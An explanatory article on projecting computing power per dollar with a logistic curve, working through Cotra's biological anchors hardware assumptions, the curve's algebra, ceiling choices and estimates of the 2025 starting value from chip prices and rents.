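# Forecasting computing power per dollar with a logistic curve that levels off

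## What the forecast is for and what it measures

A forecast of computing price-performance projects how much calculation a sum of money will buy in a future year. Engineers and economists have compiled records of price-performance going back to 1940. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the measure because of how today's AI models are trained. A program adjusts the model over a vast number of examples, and each adjustment requires arithmetic on chips that cost money. Estimating what a developer could afford to train in 2040 or 2080 therefore requires a price of computation for those years.

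Forecasters often project computing power per dollar with a logistic curve, which grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time and then flattens as it nears a maximum. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used this kind of curve to project hardware prices to 2100 (TAI means transformative AI). Many people who have since forecast AI progress start from her figures or dispute them.

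### Operations, speed and price

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on two numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. A chip that sustains 1e14 FLOP/s would need 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, to complete GPT-3's training. Ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need a little over a day.

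FLOP per dollar is the total computation a chip performs over its working life, divided by its cost. Suppose the chip above costs $10,000 and runs continuously for three years, or about 9.5e7 seconds. It performs 1e14 × 9.5e7 = 9.5e21 FLOP in that time. Dividing by the purchase price gives 9.5e17 FLOP per dollar, ignoring electricity and other data centre costs. Most historical records instead use FLOP/s per dollar, which is speed divided by purchase price. For this chip, that is 1e14 / 10,000 = 1e10 FLOP/s per dollar. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million, so a forecaster has to convert one into the other before comparing them. "Price-performance" can refer to either measure.

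An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of one million. The doubling time is the number of years FLOP per dollar takes to double while growth is still steady. The price of a fixed amount of computation halves in the same time. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, a dollar buys 16 times as much computation after a decade (four doublings), and an order of magnitude takes about 8.3 years.

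### From a price to an affordable training run

Affordable compute is a simple product:

affordable compute (FLOP) = FLOP per dollar × the most anyone will spend on one training run (dollars)

At 1e18 FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 1e27 FLOP. A developer who wants 1e28 can wait for the price to fall tenfold or spend $10 billion. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, multiplies what a given amount of computation can achieve. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, 1e27 FLOP does work that used to take 2e27.

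The price of compute can determine whether training a model is affordable. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky considered a model ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that each take days to months of thought. He estimated that training it at 2021 prices would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. If compute became a million times cheaper and nothing else changed, it would cost about $1 trillion, which is within the range that Cotra's report projects AI companies might one day be able to spend.

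Other forecasters use the same components. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has four that can be adjusted: investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute a transformative model would need. The price-performance assumption can shift the forecast by decades. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) ran predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament through Cotra's model. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, gave predictions that implied the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5. Their inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest cause of the shift, and the slower fall in prices accounted for much of the rest.

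### The biological anchors report

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation with an interest in reducing risks from advanced AI. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast episode about the report, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her working test is economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. (That this matches her 2.5-year doubling time for hardware is a coincidence.)

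She asked in which year an AI project might first be able to obtain the computation needed to train a single transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. She split it into a requirement, the number of FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, and a budget, the compute a project could afford in each later year, adjusted for algorithmic progress. Three of the report's four parts deal with the requirement, and only the fourth covers the price of hardware.

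Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for reference points in biology, the "anchors" of the title. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised the six anchors and their median requirements in 2022. The table adds the cost of meeting each requirement, assuming no algorithmic progress and a price of 1e18 FLOP per dollar, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

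| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Cost at 1e18 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | $1e10 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | $1e14 |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | $1e15 |
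| Neural network, medium horizon | As above for neural networks, with feedback after 1e3 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | $3e16 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e37 | $1e19 |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | $1e23 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. In her formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon, so a task with feedback after an hour takes 3,600 times as much compute to learn as one with feedback after a second, other things equal. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty for the neural network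 anchors.

She gave those three anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For any year, the probability that someone can afford a transformative model is the share of this weighted distribution that lies below that year's budget. Her median was about 2050.

An error in FLOP per dollar makes all the anchors affordable too early or all of them too late, whereas errors in the individual anchors can partly cancel. A tenfold error in FLOP per dollar therefore matters more than it seems to beside the medians in the table, which span thirteen orders of magnitude.

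Three inputs move the budget over time, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a research series on the role of computing in AI forecasts, describes all three as logistic curves:

- FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and at first doubles about every two years. It cannot exceed 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest national economy, which itself grows by 3% a year.
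- Algorithmic progress halves the computation required every two to three years or so, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude that depends on the anchor.

Six years on, Astral Codex Ten drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison with measured data and judged that Cotra's inputs for spending and FLOP per dollar had been close. But algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 200% a year, against the roughly 30% she assumed, and a median date around 2050 no longer looked plausible. The comparison covers only the first few years of the price curve, when it was still rising steadily, so it can't yet show whether the forecast ceiling is right.

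### What Cotra assumed about hardware, and how far she trusted it

The full hardware assumption is that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after about six orders of magnitude of progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that hardware gained twice as many orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s.

An independent record allows a rough check. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on technological trends, reports a series by Muehlhauser and Rieber in which computing per dollar grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years to 2014. That average pace, one order of magnitude every 5.2 years, gives about 11.5 in 60 years, and half of that is a little under six. The agreement is only approximate because the series counts millions of instructions per second rather than FLOP. Still, compared with this record, Cotra assumed that growth would be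 slower (8.3 years per order of magnitude rather than 5.2) and would eventually level off.

Cotra did not put much trust in these numbers. In remarks that Hadshar collected, she called her price estimates "unusually unstable" and said that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She considered these estimates "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in the report.

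Most of Cotra's other estimates carried more absolute uncertainty, but hardware was where she could most easily have done better. Semiconductor professionals write detailed forecasts of cost-efficiency, and she had neither read that literature nor interviewed any hardware experts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* likewise says that the effort went mostly into the compute requirement, and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, warned readers that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

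Cotra considered her forecast most solid until about 2040, and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that. This is a sensible cutoff. A 2.5-year doubling time produces eight doublings between 2020 and 2040, a factor of 256, which is far below the million-fold ceiling. A reader who cares only about those two decades can almost ignore the ceiling and focus on the doubling time. The ceiling begins to matter in the later decades, where Cotra was least confident.

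### Why the curve should level off at all

The simplest alternative is to assume that the doubling continues. At one doubling every 2.5 years, computing power per dollar would double 32 times from 2020 to 2100, growing by a factor of about 4.3 billion, or 9.6 orders of magnitude. A dollar in 2100 would then buy about 4,300 times as much computation as it would under a ceiling of one million times the 2020 level.

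It is hard to say where all of that would come from. Much of the historical gain came from fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, into the same space, and transistors cannot shrink for ever. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2021 analysis of physical and manufacturing limits by a writer known as Veedrac, which concluded that density could likely improve 20- to 100-fold. Even a 100-fold improvement supplies only two of the 9.6 orders of magnitude. Cheaper manufacturing, more specialised designs and technologies not yet on the market would have to provide the remaining factor of 43 million. The year 2100 is also an arbitrary stopping point. Each further 25 years of steady doubling multiplies the total by another thousand, so a pure exponential eventually implies prices that no known technology could reach.

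A ceiling also slows later growth in affordable compute. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a tenfold gain takes 8.3 years and a millionfold gain about 50. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that once prices and algorithms have both reached their limits in Cotra's model, affordable compute grows only as fast as GDP. At 3% a year, a tenfold gain takes 78 years, so requirements still far out of reach when the curve flattens stay out of reach for decades.

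The argument against a ceiling is historical. Computing has moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and price-performance kept improving through the changes. A forecaster in the vacuum-tube era who set a ceiling from the limits of vacuum tubes would have been badly wrong. Cotra lists optical, quantum and reversible computing and three-dimensional circuits among the possible sources of later gains. Her six orders of magnitude already include some allowance for the unknown, and how much to allow is a matter of judgement. A forecaster can build any allowance into a logistic curve, which needs three numbers: a starting value, a doubling time and a ceiling.

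## Writing down the curve

Under steady doubling, FLOP per dollar grows by the same percentage every year, however high it has already climbed. A logistic curve adds one assumption: the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. When FLOP per dollar stands at 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling it grows at half the original rate, and at the ceiling it stops. In symbols:

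growth rate of P = r × (1 − P/C)

P is FLOP per dollar, C is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while P is still tiny compared with C. Forecasters usually give the doubling time, T, instead of r. The two are related by r = 0.693/T, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A doubling time of 2.5 years makes r about 0.277, which compounds to 32% a year.

### From the growth rate to a formula

The algebra is easiest to follow in prices. Cotra starts at 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and sets a ceiling of 1e24. Buying 1e24 FLOP therefore costs 1e24 / 4e17 = $2.5 million in 2025 and $1 at the ceiling. That $1 is the floor on the price, and the other $2,499,999 is an excess that progress can remove.

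For any ceiling, the cost of C FLOP is C/P dollars and the excess is C/P − 1. When P grows at the rate r × (1 − P/C), the cost falls at that same percentage rate. In dollars per year, the fall is

(C/P) × r × (1 − P/C) = r × (C/P − 1)

The right-hand side is r times the excess. Anything that shrinks at a constant percentage rate has a fixed halving time, and here that time is T. If P0 is the starting value, then after t years

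C/P − 1 = (C/P0 − 1) × 2^(−t/T)

Solving for P gives the logistic equation:

P(t) = C / (1 + (C/P0 − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

- P(t) is FLOP per dollar t years after the start.
- P0 is FLOP per dollar at the start.
- C is the ceiling, in the same units as P0.
- T is the doubling time in years, far below the ceiling.
- 2^(−t/T) is the fraction of the excess that remains after t years. It is 1/2 after one doubling time, 1/4 after two, and so on.

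A logistic forecast of FLOP per dollar is equivalent to a forecast that the price of compute has two parts, one that keeps halving at regular intervals and one that never falls. The fixed part might be energy or raw materials. It is quite a strong assumption that engineers will keep halving the other part as quickly as ever, even when most of the price is fixed.

T is the doubling time when FLOP per dollar is far below the ceiling. Growth slows as FLOP per dollar approaches the ceiling, so when it has reached a share s of the ceiling, the measured doubling time is T/(1 − s). The difference is negligible in 2025, when s is less than one part in a million, but it matters for anyone restarting the curve late in the century.

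Cotra meant C as the highest value likely by 2100, though it is easy to misread as a physical limit. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra says she would bet that FLOP per dollar "will eventually move past the plateau", perhaps by several orders of magnitude.

### The 2020 projection

Cotra's inputs are P0 = 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 (estimated from the cost of renting a chip), T = 2.5 years and C = 1e24 FLOP per dollar. She starts the curve in 2025 rather than 2020 because, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she expected the compute used in training runs to grow quickly between those years and more slowly afterwards.

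The 25 years to 2050 contain ten doubling periods, so the excess cost of 1e24 FLOP falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, from $2,499,999 to $2,441. Adding the $1 floor gives $2,442, so the value for 2050 is 1e24 / 2,442, or about 4.1e20 FLOP per dollar. The table gives the results for other years, alongside those for steady doubling from the same start.

| Year | Doubling times since 2025 | Steady doubling (FLOP per dollar) | Logistic (FLOP per dollar) | Logistic as a share of the ceiling |
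|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 4.0e17 | 4.0e17 | 0.00004% |
| 2030 | 2 | 1.6e18 | 1.6e18 | 0.0002% |
| 2040 | 6 | 2.6e19 | 2.6e19 | 0.003% |
| 2050 | 10 | 4.1e20 | 4.1e20 | 0.04% |
| 2060 | 14 | 6.6e21 | 6.5e21 | 0.7% |
| 2070 | 18 | 1.0e23 | 9.5e22 | 9.5% |
| 2075 | 20 | 4.2e23 | 3.0e23 | 30% |
| 2080 | 22 | 1.7e24 | 6.3e23 | 63% |
| 2090 | 26 | 2.7e25 | 9.6e23 | 96% |
| 2100 | 30 | 4.3e26 | 1.0e24 | 99.8% |

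The logistic and steady-doubling forecasts are practically the same for 35 years. The percentage by which the logistic falls short of steady doubling equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. In 2060 the shortfall is under 1%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. In 2075 the logistic has reached 30% of the ceiling, so it is 30% below steady doubling. By 2100 the steady-doubling forecast is about 430 times the logistic one.

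An even cruder forecast comes close to the logistic. In it, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1e24 in 2078, then stays there. The gap is largest around 2078, when this forecast is twice the logistic value. The logistic's smooth bend therefore adds little detail about how progress will end to the claim that prices keep halving until they hit a limit.

### When the slowdown comes and how long it takes

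The curve reaches its midpoint, half the ceiling, when the excess cost has shrunk to the size of the floor. In the 2020 projection 1e24 FLOP then cost $2, of which $1 is excess. Setting the excess to 1 in the equation gives the date:

years to midpoint = T × log2(C/P0 − 1)

The log2 term is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to the number in brackets. For Cotra's inputs it is 21.25, so the midpoint comes 21.25 × 2.5 ≈ 53 years after 2025, early in 2078. Steady doubling would also have reached the ceiling that year.

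Raising the ceiling tenfold adds log2(10), or 3.3, doublings to that number, which delays the midpoint by 3.3 doubling times, or 8.3 years when T is 2.5. A ceiling of 1e23 puts the midpoint in 2070, 1e25 puts it in 2086 and 1e26 in 2095. Two forecasters whose ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand therefore place the midpoint only 25 years apart. Raising the starting value tenfold brings the midpoint forward by 8.3 years.

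The doubling time affects the midpoint more, because it multiplies the whole interval. The superforecasters' figures that Hadshar put into Cotra's model are 7e17 FLOP per dollar at the start and a doubling time of 4.1 years. With the ceiling still at 1e24, the midpoint is 20.4 × 4.1 = 84 years away, in 2109. FLOP per dollar would be about 1.8e23 in 2100, only 18% of the ceiling, so the ceiling would have little effect on a forecast that ends that year.

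The same equation gives the length of the slowdown. C FLOP cost $10 at 10% of the ceiling, an excess of $9, and $1.11 at 90%, an excess of 11 cents. The excess falls by a factor of 81, which takes log2(81) = 6.3 doubling times, or 16 years when T is 2.5. In the 2020 projection, this stretch runs from 2070 to 2086.

That result doesn't depend on P0 or C. The doubling time determines both how quickly FLOP per dollar grows and how abruptly it levels off, so forecasting fast progress followed by a long, gentle slowdown requires a curve of a different shape.

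### A logistic in orders of magnitude

Charts of price-performance nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis is a factor of ten. An S-shaped curve drawn directly on such a chart is a logistic curve in the logarithm of FLOP per dollar, and it gives a very different forecast from a logistic curve in FLOP per dollar itself.

Call the logarithm L. Since log10(4e17) is 17.6 and log10(1e24) is 24, L has already covered 73% of the distance from zero to its ceiling in 2025, when FLOP per dollar itself stands at 0.00004% of its ceiling. The slowdown in L therefore begins at once. For a fair comparison, both curves should have the same start, the same ceiling and the same doubling time of 2.5 years in 2025. The equation for L is then

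L(t) = 24 / (1 + 0.3635 × e^(−0.02566t))

FLOP per dollar is 10^L. The number 0.3635 is 24/17.602 − 1, and e is the constant 2.718. With the rate set to 0.02566, L initially rises by 0.12 a year, which doubles FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years. Each doubling time in the next table is how long a doubling would take at that year's growth rate.

| Year | Logistic in FLOP per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Logistic in the logarithm (FLOP per dollar) | Doubling time (years) |
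|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0e17 | 2.5 | 4.0e17 | 2.5 |
| 2050 | 4.1e20 | 2.5 | 1.4e20 | 3.6 |
| 2075 | 3.0e23 | 3.5 | 6.4e21 | 5.9 |
| 2100 | 1.0e24 | over 1,000 | 6.2e22 | 10 |

The logarithmic curve loses a tenth of its growth rate by 2033, while the ordinary logistic curve, in FLOP per dollar, doesn't lose that much until 2070. By 2075 the forecasts differ by a factor of 46, enough to determine whether a large training run is affordable. The median requirement of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3e34 FLOP, would cost about $100 billion in 2075 on the ordinary logistic curve and $4.7 trillion on the logarithmic one, before accounting for any algorithmic progress.

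One argument for the logarithmic version is that hardware progress has slowed gradually before. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra as saying that Moore's law, with a doubling time of one to two years, held reasonably well until the mid-2000s, but that effective FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double between about 2008 and 2018. A curve that bends in the logarithm of FLOP per dollar can produce a slowdown like that. A logistic in FLOP per dollar with a ceiling of 1e24 can't do so this far below its ceiling, because its growth rate at that stage should be constant to within one part in a million.

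But the logarithmic version's forecast depends on the unit of measurement, which is a serious defect. Suppose a forecaster counts in units of 1e15 FLOP. The starting value becomes 400 units per dollar and the ceiling a billion, so L now runs from 2.6 towards 9. With the same start, ceiling and initial doubling time, the curve gives 1.7e23 FLOP per dollar in 2075, or 26 times as much as before. This happens because the choice of unit determines where L equals zero, and therefore how much of the climb is already over in 2025. Anyone who uses this form has to defend that zero point as a fourth input. The ordinary logistic doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the ratio of P0 to C, apart from a final multiplication by C.

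Cotra wrote her quantitative model in Python, and the published summaries of it describe the hardware curve without giving its equation. *Transformative AI and Compute* calls the curve logistic, but that word fits either version, so the exact formula remains unconfirmed.

The way her projection behaves nevertheless strongly suggests a logistic in FLOP per dollar. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* describes prices that halve roughly every 2.5 years for the next 50 years and then saturate. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also says the cost of computation reaches its minimum in about 50 years. That fits the ordinary logistic, which reaches its midpoint 53 years after its start. By then, the logarithmic curve in the table has a doubling time of nearly six years, and it is at only 6% of its ceiling in 2100, the year by which Cotra expected progress to have levelled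 off.

### A fixed ceiling or a fixed gain

A forecaster can state a ceiling as an absolute level, such as 1e24 FLOP per dollar, or as a gain over a base year, such as six orders of magnitude. Cotra's model uses an absolute level, while *Transformative AI and Compute* and Epoch AI both describe a gain.

The two descriptions agree only roughly. The ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar is 2.5 million times the 2025 value of 4e17, or 6.4 orders of magnitude higher. If FLOP per dollar also doubled every 2.5 years between 2020 and 2025, its 2020 value was 1e17, seven orders of magnitude below the ceiling. A ceiling six orders of magnitude above the 2020 value would be 1e23, a tenth of the figure in Cotra's model. "Six orders of magnitude" is a fair summary of her assumption, but it is too imprecise for calculations unless the base year is given.

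The difference grows when someone revises the starting value. Hadshar reports that in 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the original. If the ceiling is fixed at 1e24, this revision leaves hardware less room to improve. If the ceiling is defined as 2.5 million times the starting value, it rises to 9.5e24. The doubling time is 2.5 years in every column below.

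| Year | Original start, ceiling 1e24 | Revised start, ceiling 1e24 | Revised start, ceiling 9.5e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0e17 | 3.8e18 | 3.8e18 |
| 2050 | 4.1e20 | 3.9e21 | 3.9e21 |
| 2075 | 3.0e23 | 8.0e23 | 2.8e24 |
| 2100 | 1.0e24 | 1.0e24 | 9.5e24 |
| Midpoint | 2078 | 2070 | 2078 |

With an absolute ceiling, the revision makes the curve reach every level of price-performance about eight years earlier but does not change its final level. With a relative ceiling, the revision multiplies FLOP per dollar by 9.5 in every year but does not change when growth slows. The choice of ceiling matters little for forecasts of 2050, but by 2100 it makes a difference of almost an order of magnitude in FLOP per dollar.

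How the ceiling was estimated determines whether to treat it as a fixed level or as a gain over the starting level. An estimate based on physical limits, such as the least energy an operation can use, gives a fixed ceiling, so better chips today leave less room for improvement. An estimate based on history, such as half the orders of magnitude that hardware gained over the previous 60 years, gives a gain over the starting level, so a higher starting level raises the ceiling.

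A forecaster who revises P0 needs to know what went into the old figure before deciding whether to leave C alone. Cotra raised her starting value partly because a newer chip did more computation per dollar, and partly because large companies pay less for chips than the rental price she had used. The better chip is progress towards a fixed limit. The discount corrects the price, and if large buyers still get it in 2090, it raises the ceiling by the same factor as the starting value.

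## Setting the starting value

The starting value is the only input to the curve that a forecaster can check against today's market, yet Cotra's two published values for 2025 differ by a factor of 9.5. Manufacturers publish a chip's speed and sellers set its price, but converting these into FLOP per dollar takes several more choices, which careful people can easily make differently.

### From a chip's specifications to FLOP per dollar

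For a chip that a developer buys, the conversion is

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × working life in seconds) / (chip + share of server + electricity, in dollars)

For a chip that a developer rents, it is

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) / rent per hour

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 AI chips, collects these speeds. Most chips have several peak speeds, one for each number format, meaning the number of bits the chip uses to store a number. A chip can usually process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. People use "FLOP" for operations in any format, as *Transformative AI and Compute* notes, so anyone forecasting FLOP per dollar needs to state which format they assume.

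Rent is easier to work with than a purchase price because it covers the chip, the server, the electricity and the owner's profit, and the forecaster does not have to assume how long the chip will last. But rent changes with supply and demand, and list prices can be far above what a large customer pays. A purchase price is closer to the cost of the hardware, but the forecaster must add the other costs and estimate how long the chip will last.

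Three years is a common choice, though chips can last much longer. MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter, quotes a cloud company that has rented out A100 chips, introduced in 2020, on a contract running into 2029. Counting all nine years would make computation look too cheap, because an old chip competes with newer ones and its work loses value. Suppose the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and the value of an old chip's work falls just as fast. Then N years of work are worth

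(2.5 / 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−N/2.5))

years of work at today's prices. Six years of work are worth 2.9, nine are worth 3.3, and even a chip that never failed would reach only 3.6. Three years is therefore about right for a chip that runs for six.

Utilisation is below 100% mainly because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. Cotra assumed one-third in 2020, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of the computing available to AI companies through 2027, assumes 40%. Better software raises the figure, but hardware trends may lower it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that chips' arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data, doubles only every 4.1 years. The purchase formula also assumes that the chip is never idle. If it is busy only 80% of the time, FLOP per dollar falls by a fifth.

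### Reconstructing the 2020 estimate

Cotra's reference chip was the V100, made by Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Its advertised peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 1.25e14 FLOP/s. She used a rent of about $1 an hour and utilisation of about one-third, which gives

1.25e14 × 1/3 × 3,600 / 1 = 1.5e17 FLOP per dollar

Her value of 4e17 for 2025 implies a slightly lower figure for 2020, 1e17. All three inputs are round numbers, and a rent of $1.50 instead of $1 would explain the whole difference.

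The rent is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*, a guide written when the V100 was Nvidia's current generation, lists the chip at about $3 an hour from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The same companies charged between $0.61 and $0.93 for "preemptible" access, which they can withdraw at any time. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, these prices give between 4.9e16 and 2.5e17 FLOP per dollar. Her $1 is near the preemptible price, so it was already low for an ordinary customer.

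### The 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra concluded that her 2020 figure had been nearly ten times too low. Hadshar quotes the three reasons she gave. Where Cotra gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Input | 2020 report | 2022 revision | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100, two to three times as powerful per dollar | 2.5 |
| Price | Rental price of about $1 an hour | Large companies pay two to three times less | 2.5 |
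| Utilisation | About one-third | About one-half | 1.5 |

The factors multiply to 9.4, which raises the value for 2025 from 4e17 to about 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. The low ends of the ranges would have given 2.4e18 and the high ends 5.4e18.

The first correction is needed largely because the starting value came from an older chip. Cotra wrote that the V100 came out in 2018 and was a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020. The A100 went on sale in late 2020, just after she finished her report. At her own doubling time, two years of progress multiply FLOP per dollar by 1.7, which accounts for most of the 2.5-fold correction. Any forecast that uses an ageing chip's FLOP per dollar as the current year's value will start too low.

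The discount depends on who is buying. The first project able to afford a transformative model will almost certainly be a very large customer, so it makes sense to use a large customer's price. The utilisation correction is the smallest, and further gains from it are limited, since raising utilisation from one-half to 100% would only double FLOP per dollar.

### A value for the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates the average price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. At the end of 2025, the average was about 1.4e12 bit-operations per second per dollar. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, which gives bit-operations per second.

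The conversion takes three steps:

1. Dividing by 16 bits gives 1.4e12 / 16 = 8.75e10 FLOP/s per dollar.
2. Three years is 9.47e7 seconds, so a dollar buys 8.75e10 × 9.47e7 = 8.3e18 FLOP at peak speed.
3. At 40% utilisation, that becomes 8.3e18 × 0.4 = 3.3e18 FLOP per dollar.

The first step is exact only for chips whose speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for just over half of spending in the quarter, speeds up by more than that at 4 bits, so 3.3e18 is probably a little high for 16-bit training. The method is only precise enough to support an estimate of about 3e18.

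Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Assumption | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Average chip, 16-bit, three years, 40% utilisation, chip price only | 3.3e18 |
| Utilisation of one-third | 2.8e18 |
| Utilisation of one-half | 4.1e18 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6.6e18 |
| Google's TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 8.5e18 |
| Nvidia's H100, at its 2025 price of $26,000 | 1.4e18 |
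| Server costs added (assumed to be a third of the chip's price) | 2.5e18 |
| Server and electricity costs added | 2.3e18 |

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the figure if utilisation doesn't fall and the model trains as well with less precise numbers. A forecaster who includes this gain in the starting value should not count it again as future progress. Cotra's 2020 report listed a factor of about two from 8-bit arithmetic among the improvements still to come.

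The TPU v6e does well partly because of how Epoch AI prices it. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. This difference barely affects the average, because most of the money goes to Nvidia. The H100, GB200 and GB300 lines on their own come to about 3.0e18 for the same quarter. The difference matters much more in a forecast about a particular company. Google could well be among the first able to afford an enormous training run, and the forecast should then use Google's own cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* suggests similarly removing the profit margin from the retail prices of Nvidia's chips to find a lower bound on the cost of hardware.

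Server and electricity costs, by contrast, lower FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's prices cover the chip or module but not the server. This estimate assumes, as a round figure, that the server adds a third to the price of each chip. A reader's comment on Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, puts the power draw of an H100 at nearly a kilowatt, or about 26,300 kilowatt-hours over three years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $2,630, or 10% of the chip's price. If electricity also adds 10% for the average chip, total cost rises by 43% and FLOP per dollar falls to 2.3e18.

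Costs outside the chip may also narrow the gap between generations. Epoch AI's figures give the H100 57% of the performance per dollar of the newer GB200 and 43% of that of the GB300. IFP, a think tank, compared whole clusters and estimated that advanced chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, offer about 70% of the performance per dollar of the newer Blackwell generation for training. An estimate based on chip prices and datasheets may therefore overstate the newest hardware's performance per dollar.

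Rents give a separate check. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by the following April, according to Nishball, Nanos and colleagues' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). With a 16-bit peak of 9.9e14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the first price gives 8.4e17 FLOP per dollar and the second 6.1e17. Buying the same chip, with the server and electricity included, gives about 1.0e18. Renting should give somewhat less, since the rent includes the owner's profit. But rents also rose because demand outran supply, so a starting value taken from them would have fallen by 28% in six months even though the chip was just as fast. A forecast that runs to 2100 shouldn't start from a temporary shortage, so it is safer to average rents over several years or to use purchase prices.

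### Comparing it with Cotra's values

The end-2025 value of 3.3e18 is about eight times Cotra's original figure and 13% below her revised one. Two details affect this comparison in opposite directions.

Her model measures spending in 2020 dollars, while Epoch AI uses 2025 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 25% in between, so a 2020 dollar is worth $1.25 at the end of 2025 and buys about 4.1e18 FLOP. With server and electricity costs included, it buys 2.9e18 FLOP. Anyone who puts a new starting value into an old model has to make this adjustment or convert the model's spending figures.

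The date also matters, because Cotra's values are for 2025 and price-performance changed a great deal during that year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Epoch AI's sales data for the last quarter of 2024 give only 1.8e18 by the same method. Her revised value was too high by about a factor of two at the start of 2025 and close to correct by the end, which is a good result for a forecast made three years ahead. Her original value of 4e17 was too low throughout the year.

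### The tournament's starting value

The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse, although they were forecasting only about two years ahead. Their median for the end of 2024 was 7e17 FLOP per dollar, with a 90% interval from 3.6e17 to 1.5e18. When Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the current value was already above that interval, with almost a year and a half left before the forecast date.

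Part of the error came from old data. Many forecasters relied on a Wikipedia table of prices that left out recent AI hardware, and some predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. The pool was also small, with 31 or 32 superforecasters for each question used in the comparison.

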